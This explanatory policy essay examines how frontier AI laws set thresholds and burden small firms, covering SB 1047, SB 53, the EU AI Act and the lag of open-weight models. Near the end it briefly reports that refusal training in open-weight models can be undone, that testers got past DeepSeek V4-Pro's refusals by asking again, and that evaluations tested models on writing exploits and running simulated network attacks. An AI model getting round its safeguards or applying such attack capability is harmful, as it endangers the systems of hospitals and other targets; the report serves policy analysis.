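The paper suggests that fixed costs explain why the share falls as medium-sized firms become large. The rise before that may occur because many rules apply only above a certain size, and because agencies enforce rules unevenly. A firm with eight employees may be exempt from a rule, or it may ignore the rule and never be inspected.

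These figures measure what firms spent under laws that already exempt many small businesses, so they don't refute the formula. A rule with no exemptions could still burden the smallest firms most. The figures also exclude firms that never opened because of the cost, and payments to outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a ten-person firm may rely on them much more than the average firm does.

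### Do large AI developers want licences?

A company may support a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a licence requires $20 million of testing a year. An established developer that already spends $18 million on the same tests would pay only $2 million more, while a new competitor would pay the full $20 million. The established developer would gain from the rule if keeping the competitor out of the market were worth more than $2 million a year.

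A large developer could get a rule that favors its own methods without bribing or deceiving anyone. A licensing agency would need people who know how to test frontier models, and many of them work for frontier developers. Officials would ask those companies what good testing looks like, and the companies would describe their own. The agency might hire some of their staff, and its officials might hope to work for them later. After a few years, a newcomer with a cheaper way to make a model safe could find that its method did not qualify under the official standard.

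Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has often warned about this kind of regulatory capture. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote that some executives calling for AI regulation stood to profit from it, as bootleggers did from Prohibition. In 2024 the firm began a campaign for "Little Tech", its name for start-ups, arguing that large companies use regulation to protect themselves from new competitors.

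Supporters of open-weight models make a similar charge. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Open-weight developers have particular reason to worry about licences because they can't monitor or recall a model once others have copied it. A licence that required either would effectively ban open-weight releases. These critics had money at stake too, since Andreessen Horowitz profits when its start-ups grow and Meta was publishing its models' weights.

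The large developers' record only partly supports the charge. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Employees of several large developers also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which discussed licences. However, also in May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then being drafted.

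OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, although it did not require a licence. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after legislators made some of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter California law that required little beyond what the company already did.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) makes nearly the opposite accusation to Andreessen's, arguing that technology companies benefit from weaker rules and use the race with China to ask for them. He quotes OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In its submission, Google described a global competition and said policy would determine the outcome. In 2026, trade groups for large technology companies lobbied for a single national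 standard, and several frontier developers signed the White House accord.

Large developers seem to prefer national rules that they can easily meet. If they had mainly wanted licences to keep rivals out, they would probably have pushed for them more consistently after 2023. Their preference could still lead to regulatory capture, because a company that can't avoid regulation has good reason to help write it. But a company may also support a rule because it believes the danger is real, and its lobbying record alone isn't enough to tell which motive matters more.

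### How much a frontier rule would add to the barriers

The cost of training a frontier model already keeps most companies out. If a newcomer must spend $1 billion on training, an extra $20 million for compliance raises its initial costs by 2%, which is unlikely to decide whether it enters. If better methods cut the cost of training a competitive model to $100 million, the same $20 million would add 20%. A fixed compliance cost could therefore become a serious barrier as training gets cheaper, unless the rule changes too.

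Waiting for a licence could also keep a newcomer out. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits for permission to release the next one. A start-up with enough money for 12 months may not survive a nine-month wait, and investors who foresee this may not fund it.

Subsidies can offset some of the burden. Under the invented rule at the start of this section, a taxpayer-funded grant of $180,000 would reduce the smallest firm's cost from 20.5% of its revenue to 2.5%, the same share as a firm ten times its size pays. Free testing by a government laboratory might work better for a start-up that lacks specialists as well as money, though the start-up would still have to wait for its test.

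An agency can also make capture less likely by employing its own experts and consulting academics and small developers as well as large ones. It can rotate its staff and make officials wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated. But a long waiting period could deter the specialists the agency most needs, especially when frontier developers pay much more. Publishing the reasons for each standard would at least help outsiders notice when a requirement suits one company's methods and does little for safety.

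### What the GDPR implies for rules that exempt small firms

The GDPR could push small app developers out of the market because it applied to them. If a frontier law exempts small firms, however it defines them, both F and v are zero for those firms. The fall in apps or venture deals after the GDPR is therefore not a sound basis for forecasting how California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act will affect start-ups.

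Regulation could still affect exempt firms through their customers. Websites cut back on small suppliers after the GDPR, and a bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with audited safety plans to an exempt one. The exempt developer could pay for a voluntary audit to reassure the bank, but it would then bear the fixed cost anyway. This risk is probably greater under a licensing regime, because buyers could easily take a licence as a sign of quality.

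Start-ups that depend on larger companies can also face uncertainty about how those companies will comply. Jia and colleagues note that many young companies relied on large platforms' approach to the GDPR, but many platforms announced their plans only around the day the law took effect, and some changed them later. Companies that build on frontier models could face the same problem if developers change their terms of use to comply with a new law.

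The rebound Johnson and colleagues observed might not happen under a frontier law. European regulators had to oversee a huge number of companies, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the resources to do their jobs. An agency responsible for a dozen frontier developers could check each one every year, so any advantage the law gave large firms might last longer than it did among web suppliers.

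## How thresholds limit the rules to a few developers

Frontier laws exempt most firms by setting a threshold of computation, spending, revenue or capability below which a rule does not apply. Whether a law spares small firms depends on where legislators set the threshold and how well it still separates those firms from frontier developers as the technology changes.

### What a threshold has to do

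Ideally, developers can tell whether they are above the threshold before they spend any money, and regulators can check this cheaply. The threshold should also separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and firms that can afford to comply from firms that can't. No single measure does all of this, partly because a firm with little revenue can still build a dangerous model.

| Measure | Known before training? | Cheap to check? | Tracks risk? | Tracks ability to pay? |
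|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly | Fairly, from the developer's records | Roughly | Roughly |
| Training cost | Mostly, but prices change | Fairly | Roughly | Fairly well |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all | Well, except for firms with large losses |
| Measured capability | No | No | Best, if the tests work | No |
| Company's spending on AI research | Yes | Fairly | Roughly | Well |

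A common way to estimate training compute in advance is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six, roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

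Epoch AI gives the same figure. It is almost four times the EU's threshold for stricter duties and well under half of California's threshold. Meta could have calculated it before training began.

Training compute is harder to calculate when a model goes through several kinds of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that the initial stage once used about 99% of a model's training compute, but later stages now use an estimated 10% to 20%. They also ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. Two states could answer these questions differently, so the same model could fall under the law in only one of them.

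Training compute is also a weaker guide to capability than it used to be. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when given more time to work on them, which uses compute after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although OpenAI almost certainly trained it with less than 10^26 FLOP. Conversely, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

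A threshold based on training cost can keep exempting smaller firms as computation gets cheaper. However, cost depends on prices as well as on the model, so a company that owns its chips may report a lower cost than one that rents them for the same training run.

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, since companies already keep accounts. It is also a poor measure of danger, because a company can finish a dangerous model before it has any customers.

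A threshold based on measured capability is closest to what legislators care about, but small developers might have to pay for tests to prove they were exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company has less reason to look for a dangerous ability if finding one would make the company subject to the law.

### Three tests applied to three firms

The EU AI Act's stricter duties start above 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and can argue that its model should be exempt from the stricter duties. The ordinary duties have a much lower threshold. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the EU's AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or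 video.

California's SB 53 sets two levels of duties. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, as the National Law Review explains. A company therefore knows by January whether the heavier duties will apply to it that year.

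The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the AI Kill Switch Act applies to a company only if three conditions are met. The computing power used to develop the AI system must be worth more than $100 million. The company must operate the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year.

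The table shows how these tests apply to three invented firms that all do business in the EU and California. The laboratory and the open-weight developer train their own models. The start-up makes the contract-reading tool by adapting one of the laboratory's models.

| | Leading laboratory | Open-weight developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP, to adapt a model |
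| Value of that computation | $260 million | $130 million | Under $1,000 |
| Annual revenue | $35 billion | $60 million | $5 million |
| EU stricter duties | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | No | No |

All three laws cover the laboratory but not the start-up, though the EU has separate rules for firms that modify models. The laws differ on the open-weight developer. The EU's stricter duties apply to it in full, and if complying cost the illustrative $20 million a year, that would be a third of its revenue. California requires less. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, including those with revenue below $500 million (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but the open-weight developer would not need a safety framework.

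The Kill Switch Act would not cover the open-weight developer because its revenue is too low. If the developer only published its model for download, it would also fall outside the bill because it would not be offering a hosted service. This makes some practical sense, since the developer could not shut down copies on other people's computers. But the bill could cover a cloud company that ran the same model for its customers if the company earned enough from doing so.

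The start-up could lose its exemption from the Kill Switch Act even if it never trains a model. If its contract-reading tool earned $500 million a year, the start-up would have to be able to shut it down. Most businesses are far from earning that much, and TechTarget published an interview predicting that few companies would reach the threshold.

The laws also differ in which revenue they count. Suppose a retailer with $5 billion in sales trains a frontier model and earns $10 million from it. California would count all the retailer's sales and apply the heavier duties, while the Kill Switch Act would count only the $10 million. Total sales are a better measure of whether the company can afford to comply, and revenue from the model is a better measure of how widely people use it.

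The bill's cost test also leaves unclear which date's prices apply. It values computation at the prevailing US price of cloud computing, which treats companies that own chips the same as those that rent them, but this could mean the price at the time of training or a later one. If the price fell by 30%, computation worth $120 million during training would be worth only $84 million, and the bill might no longer cover the system. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which could settle the question but could also bring new companies under the bill.

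### Who is covered now

Epoch AI estimates that 33 of the large models in its table, which stops around mid-2025, used at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22. The 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them, and the other nine developers include Mistral, a French start-up, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company. The EU's stricter threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore already reached beyond a handful of American laboratories, although it applies only to models offered in the EU.

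The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That list would be a better guide to the law's reach than outside estimates. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the AI Office sent requests about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies. That figure can mislead readers about how many developers the systemic-risk rules cover, because the requests concern duties that begin at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Hundreds of models may exceed that threshold, since Epoch knew of at least 324 that probably had by May 2025.

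California's count is smaller and less certain. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also claims that no current model has reached 10^26 FLOP and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. The company count and the claims about compute can't both be right, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training a model above that threshold or starting to.

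The claim about existing models is wrong. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and rates that estimate as high-precision. It estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but calls that figure speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

Epoch's table therefore identifies two developers above California's threshold in mid-2025, one of them tentatively. The true number could easily have been higher, because outsiders have to estimate compute figures that developers such as OpenAI know. Epoch put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but when it tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold.

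It would be surprising if OpenAI and Google were still below 10^26 FLOP in December 2026, given how much they spend on computation. The range of five to eight companies that Brookings gives is therefore plausible, even though Brookings's account of the threshold is implausible. The disclosure statements that Illinois requires from January 2027 should soon provide better evidence.

### What happens when the line stays still

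A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year if training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated trends in spending, chip performance and the number of notable models (those highly cited, widely used or otherwise important). The table shows its forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP.

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Hardware for the largest training run in 2030 |
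|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

Another forecast, from April 2025, used data on models released from 2017 to 2023. It gave a 90% range of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. It also projected that the number of new models above each threshold would grow every year.

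These forecasts count models, and the number of regulated companies would be much lower because one developer may release several models a year. The 33 models, for example, came from 12 developers. In California, the revenue test would also exempt small companies from the heavier duties, even those that passed 10^26 FLOP.

It is hard to tell whether the forecasts are coming true. Epoch AI expected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Its mid-2025 table gives numerical estimates above that level for two models, and Grok 4, released that July, is a third. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a frontier run in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

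Developers may have stopped greatly increasing the size of single training runs. Transformer reports that they have invested heavily in experiments to find more efficient ways to train. They may also have made larger runs without disclosing them. If developers did stop scaling up, the forecasts are probably too high, but undisclosed runs could have produced an unknown number of models above the threshold.

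A threshold can instead be set relative to the largest training run so far. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's computation. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer then trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 would still be above it, but Claude Opus 4 would fall below it on Epoch's estimate.

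This keeps the number of covered models much steadier. In the April 2025 forecast, such a rule captures 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch's median scenario has 11 notable models above a tenth of the largest run in 2030. A regulator with a small staff could plan for numbers like these. Developers could also plan fairly safely because the threshold never falls, so a rival's larger run might release them from the rule but could not bring them under it.

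The drawback of a relative threshold is that a model does not become safer when someone else trains a bigger one. If a model can help a terrorist make a virus, it can still do so after the threshold rises above it. A relative threshold makes sense for rules meant to investigate unfamiliar dangers at the frontier, but much less sense for rules against a known danger. It also gives great influence to whoever does the largest training run. One huge but disappointing model could exempt several more capable ones, and the regulator could not set the threshold at all if developers kept their largest runs secret.

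### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is the best-known attempt to regulate frontier developers with a narrow threshold. Its final version would have applied to developers that trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. They would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers whose failure to comply led to such harm.

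Supporters, including the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that it would require the richest developers to do safety work that many had already promised. A start-up that could not spend $100 million on training would have no obligations under the bill. Supporters reasoned that a company that could afford a training run on that scale could also afford to test the resulting model.

Perhaps the most common criticism of the compute threshold, described by Ball and Ramakrishnan, was that falling prices would bring more and more ordinary models under the law. Legislators largely answered this by adding the $100 million condition. Suppose 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million in 2023, as Anderljung and colleagues roughly estimated, and the price then fell by 30% a year. The same amount of compute would cost about $17 million in 2028. A compute threshold alone would cover a company that spent this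 much, but the final version of SB 1047 would not.

Other critics objected that the 10^26 FLOP threshold was arbitrary. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that no research had shown models above that level to be particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. But they point out that laws often use rough proxies, and that the bill's supporters meant the threshold to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

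The most serious objection to narrow targeting was that the bill could still hurt firms it did not cover. Start-ups and universities depend on open-weight models from large developers. If Meta feared a lawsuit over what strangers did with its models, it might stop publishing them, and everyone who built on them would be worse off. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, was among those who warned that the bill would hurt small companies and academic research. The bill never took effect, so neither side could prove whether Meta would have changed its policy.

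Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

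Neither argument was that the bill covered too many small firms, and a law that followed Newsom's reasoning could cover many more. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that regulated uses of AI in areas such as hiring and insurance. It exempted small businesses as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, but it would have applied to developers, distributors and ordinary companies that used AI. Read literally, it might have required a company to write a risk plan before it advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm would influence who saw the ad. Newsom said that covering only a few developers leaves out some dangers, but a law that covers uses applies to a huge number of harmless activities.

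After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academic leaders to advise on a better approach. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They recommend that legislators decide what a rule is for before choosing its threshold, and that they be ready to change what the threshold measures as well as the number. They took no position on any particular bill.

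California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. The table compares it with its predecessor and relies on the law firm ZwillGen's account for most of the duties SB 53 dropped.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million revenue |
| Safety procedures before training | Yes | No |
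| Annual independent audit | Yes | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Penalties | Sizeable share of computing cost | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 became narrower in the legislature. To satisfy opponents, legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also excluded models below the compute threshold. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, instead of the definitions changing automatically, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

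These changes do little to answer Newsom's first objection. SB 53 still uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so a small, specialised and dangerous model would escape it, as it would have escaped SB 1047. The burden on covered developers changed most. Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53, which suggests that the duties mattered to developers at least as much as the threshold did.

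In one respect, SB 53 covers more companies than its predecessor would have, because it has no minimum training cost. A company that trains a 10^26 FLOP model for $17 million must publish a transparency report. That duty is light today, but the lack of a cost minimum will matter much more if California later requires audits or a licence for every frontier developer.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

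Ball, the former White House adviser, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, would make the company the basic unit of regulation. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computation.

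They compare frontier developers with banks, whose products also change constantly. A failure in a bank's internal procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself as well as what it sells.

A rule that examines models one at a time could miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a method for training powerful models, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one can act independently and the other contains the knowledge needed to make biological weapons.

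Supervising the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Under a model-based rule, someone has to decide which changes to a model require a new report. A company-based rule could require regular reports on any new dangerous abilities, plus an extra report before a major decision. This might reduce paperwork for a developer that updates its models every few weeks.

A $1 billion test would probably cover only the laboratory among the three invented firms. The start-up could never reach $1 billion by accident, and the open-weight developer could train several more models before coming close.

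One objection is that companies could split themselves up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. They also think evasion would be obvious among so few firms. This is fairly convincing, because a developer would struggle to hide that two of its subsidiaries were working on the same model.

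The threshold would still need updating. $1 billion is a fiftieth of OpenAI's expected computation budget for 2026, and after a few more years of growth, a threshold at that level might cover firms far from the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect company thresholds to need fewer changes than compute thresholds. They may be right, but budgets in this industry have not been stable either.

A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not then be enough. They argue that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks, but that society would need other protections against other developers' models, such as stronger defences for critical infrastructure. Strict limits on who may own or use capable models might also become necessary, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think these would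 threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

Legislators can combine the two approaches by choosing which companies to cover based on the models they train, then regulating how those companies operate. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 already partly does this. It covers companies that train a large model, but their safety frameworks must also address company-wide matters, such as how they protect their models from theft and how they use them internally.

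## Firms and models just below the threshold

A rule that applies only above a threshold can discourage companies from growing past it. It can also miss dangerous models that fall below it.

### When growth costs more than it earns

Suppose a company earns $490 million a year and keeps 30% of that as profit. Once its revenue passes $500 million, a safety law will cost it $20 million a year. These figures are illustrative. The company now makes a profit of $147 million, but if it grew to $501 million its profit would drop to about $130 million. To be as well off as before, it needs revenue R such that:

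0.30R − 20 = 147

This gives R of about $557 million. Growth of less than about 14% would leave the owners worse off, so they might turn down a new product that would add $50 million in sales.

The result depends on the cost of complying and the company's profit on each extra dollar of sales. A software company may make more on an extra sale than on its average sale, because it has already paid to develop the product.

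| Annual compliance cost | Profit on each extra dollar of sales | Revenue above which growth pays |
|---|---|---|
| $2.8 million | 30 cents | $500 million |
| $20 million | 60 cents | $523 million |
| $20 million | 30 cents | $557 million |
| $100 million | 30 cents | $823 million |

The first row uses the highest estimate of the hours required by New York's RAISE Act, priced at $1,000 each. At that cost, the threshold gives this company no reason to stay small.

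### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law has such a threshold at 50 employees. A company that reaches it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, followed 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007 and measured their innovation by their patents. The share of firms with a patent rose almost in a straight line with the number of employees, except for a sharp dip just below 50.

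A dip could have other causes, so the study also examined how patenting changed when demand for a firm's exports grew. A 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1% on average, but by much less at firms with 45 to 49 employees.

The rules seem to have discouraged minor inventions but not major ones. Aghion and his co-authors found no clear effect on patents among the 10% most cited in their field. A firm with 49 employees gains little from an invention that lets it hire two more people, because crossing the threshold brings extra duties, but an invention that doubles its size is worth those duties. Highly cited patents are rarer, though, so an effect on them would be harder to detect.

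For the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7%. They infer the tax from how steeply patenting rises with firm size. The slope for firms with at least 50 employees is 0.949 times the slope for firms with fewer than 45. In their model:

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)) = 0.949

Here τ is the tax, and η measures how fast research costs rise as a firm tries to innovate more. Earlier research suggests η is about 1.5, which makes the exponent 2 and τ about 0.026.

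The 5.7% figure is much less certain than the finding that firms near the threshold hold back. The two slopes differ by less than the statistical error in measuring them. When the economists varied the tax to reflect that error, the middle half of their results ran from about 1% to 10.5%.

The figure is also a poor guide to frontier AI. About four-fifths of the estimated loss comes from affected firms innovating less at a given size, and most of those firms are above the threshold. The model assumes that the rules cost a firm the same share of its profit however large it becomes, but a fixed compliance cost is a smaller share of profit for a larger firm.

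### Do AI developers stay below the line on purpose?

A company whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $490 million to $557 million in about ten weeks. A company growing 5% a year would take more than two and a half years. Frontier developers look much more like the first company. Anthropic earned more than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. A revenue threshold is therefore more likely to discourage a specialised developer with steady sales than a frontier developer.

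Training compute is easier to hold down than revenue. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it to 9.9 × 10^25, just below California's threshold, using about 6% less compute and probably losing very little capability. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that compute thresholds could lead developers to game the number instead of reducing risk. That incentive is real, although Cohere trains models itself and so has an interest in how legislators set these thresholds.

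There seems to be no documented case of a developer limiting training compute to stay below a regulatory threshold. Epoch AI estimates that at least eight open-weight models released from May 2025 to January 2026 used between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. All are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a developer trying to stay just under it could have used much more compute. A shortage of chips or a preference for cheaper models would explain these numbers at least as well.

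Even if some developers were keeping models below a compute threshold to avoid regulation, outsiders would struggle to prove it. France had about three times as many firms with 40 to 45 employees as with 50 to 55, and researchers could see this pattern because they had official records on a huge number of firms. There are far fewer large AI models, and many of their compute figures are estimates.

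The French study also found that the rules shifted inventions towards automation, which lets a firm grow without hiring. A compute threshold might similarly encourage developers to look for ways to train capable models with less computation. They already have strong financial reasons to do so, and each success makes a fixed threshold less useful.

### How capability gets below a fixed line

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds can work only if the models developers can train below them remain non-dangerous. Better algorithms make that condition harder to meet every year. As a hypothetical example, suppose the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. In the third year it would need 3.7 × 10^24, below both California's threshold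 and the EU's.

Something like this has already happened. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimate for each model and the model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
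| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about the same as Grok 4 on a general index despite using roughly 1/86 of the computation. Compute would have been a poor way for a law to identify the more capable of the two models, although the scores have wide margins of error and the index does not measure danger.

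Distillation can also produce a capable model below the threshold. A developer trains a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers. The smaller model's training compute may be modest because someone else has already trained the larger one. CERRE (2025) argues that the EU AI Act's picture of a simple chain from model to product is out of date, partly because models build on each other's outputs. It also warns that training compute may soon be a poor proxy for risk.

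Distillation may not transfer every skill equally. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its newer model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is much better at general tasks than at cyberattacks. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so Fable's answers would contain few examples to copy. This explanation is a hypothesis that rests on an allegation, but if both are correct, safeguards on a regulated model can limit which skills unregulated models gain through distillation.

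Developers can also fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training.

Finally, a user can get more from a model by spending more computation when running it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem one time in ten and the user can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

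1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

None of those attempts adds to the model's training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that none imposes a duty based on the computation a model uses when it runs. Such a duty would be hard to design because the developer of an open-weight model does not know how long users will run it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months. The gap on its index was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

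The lag appears longer for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

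These estimates may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. A lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability. In the joint British and American evaluation that The Decoder describes, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, while the leading US models averaged 76%. Testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the public could not have obtained that full performance.

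A model well behind the frontier can still do serious damage. In the same test, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

AISI describes the lag between frontier and freely available models as time for defenders to prepare. If a regulated company discovers in January that its model has a dangerous cyber skill, a hospital may have until summer to fix its systems before a freely available model has the same skill. A frontier law that makes the company disclose the finding could therefore be useful even if it never covers the later model, provided that hospitals and other potential victims act quickly on the warning.

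### Which way to move the line

The EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to cover all eight of the open-weight models above. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that even the existing threshold will cover many more models by the end of 2028. Lowering it would add still more, and further improvements in algorithms would soon create pressure to lower it again.

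Raising the threshold would exempt smaller developers, but it would also exempt more capable models. Belfield expects the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes pressure on the EU both to raise and to lower its threshold after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A higher threshold would fit the EU's effort to reduce regulatory burdens, while a lower one would account for developers' ability to do more with less computation.

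How much this dilemma matters depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a lower threshold would cover 20 more developers. If each had to publish a report costing $100,000, the total would be $2 million. If each had to run tests costing $20 million, the total would be $400 million, and some of the 20 would probably stop training models. Legislators can therefore set a low threshold for cheap duties and a high one for expensive duties. This only reduces the problem, because the expensive duties may be the ones needed for a dangerous small model.

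### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, add safeguards and withdraw the model. An open-weight developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the parameters. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the parameters can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers only had to ask again.

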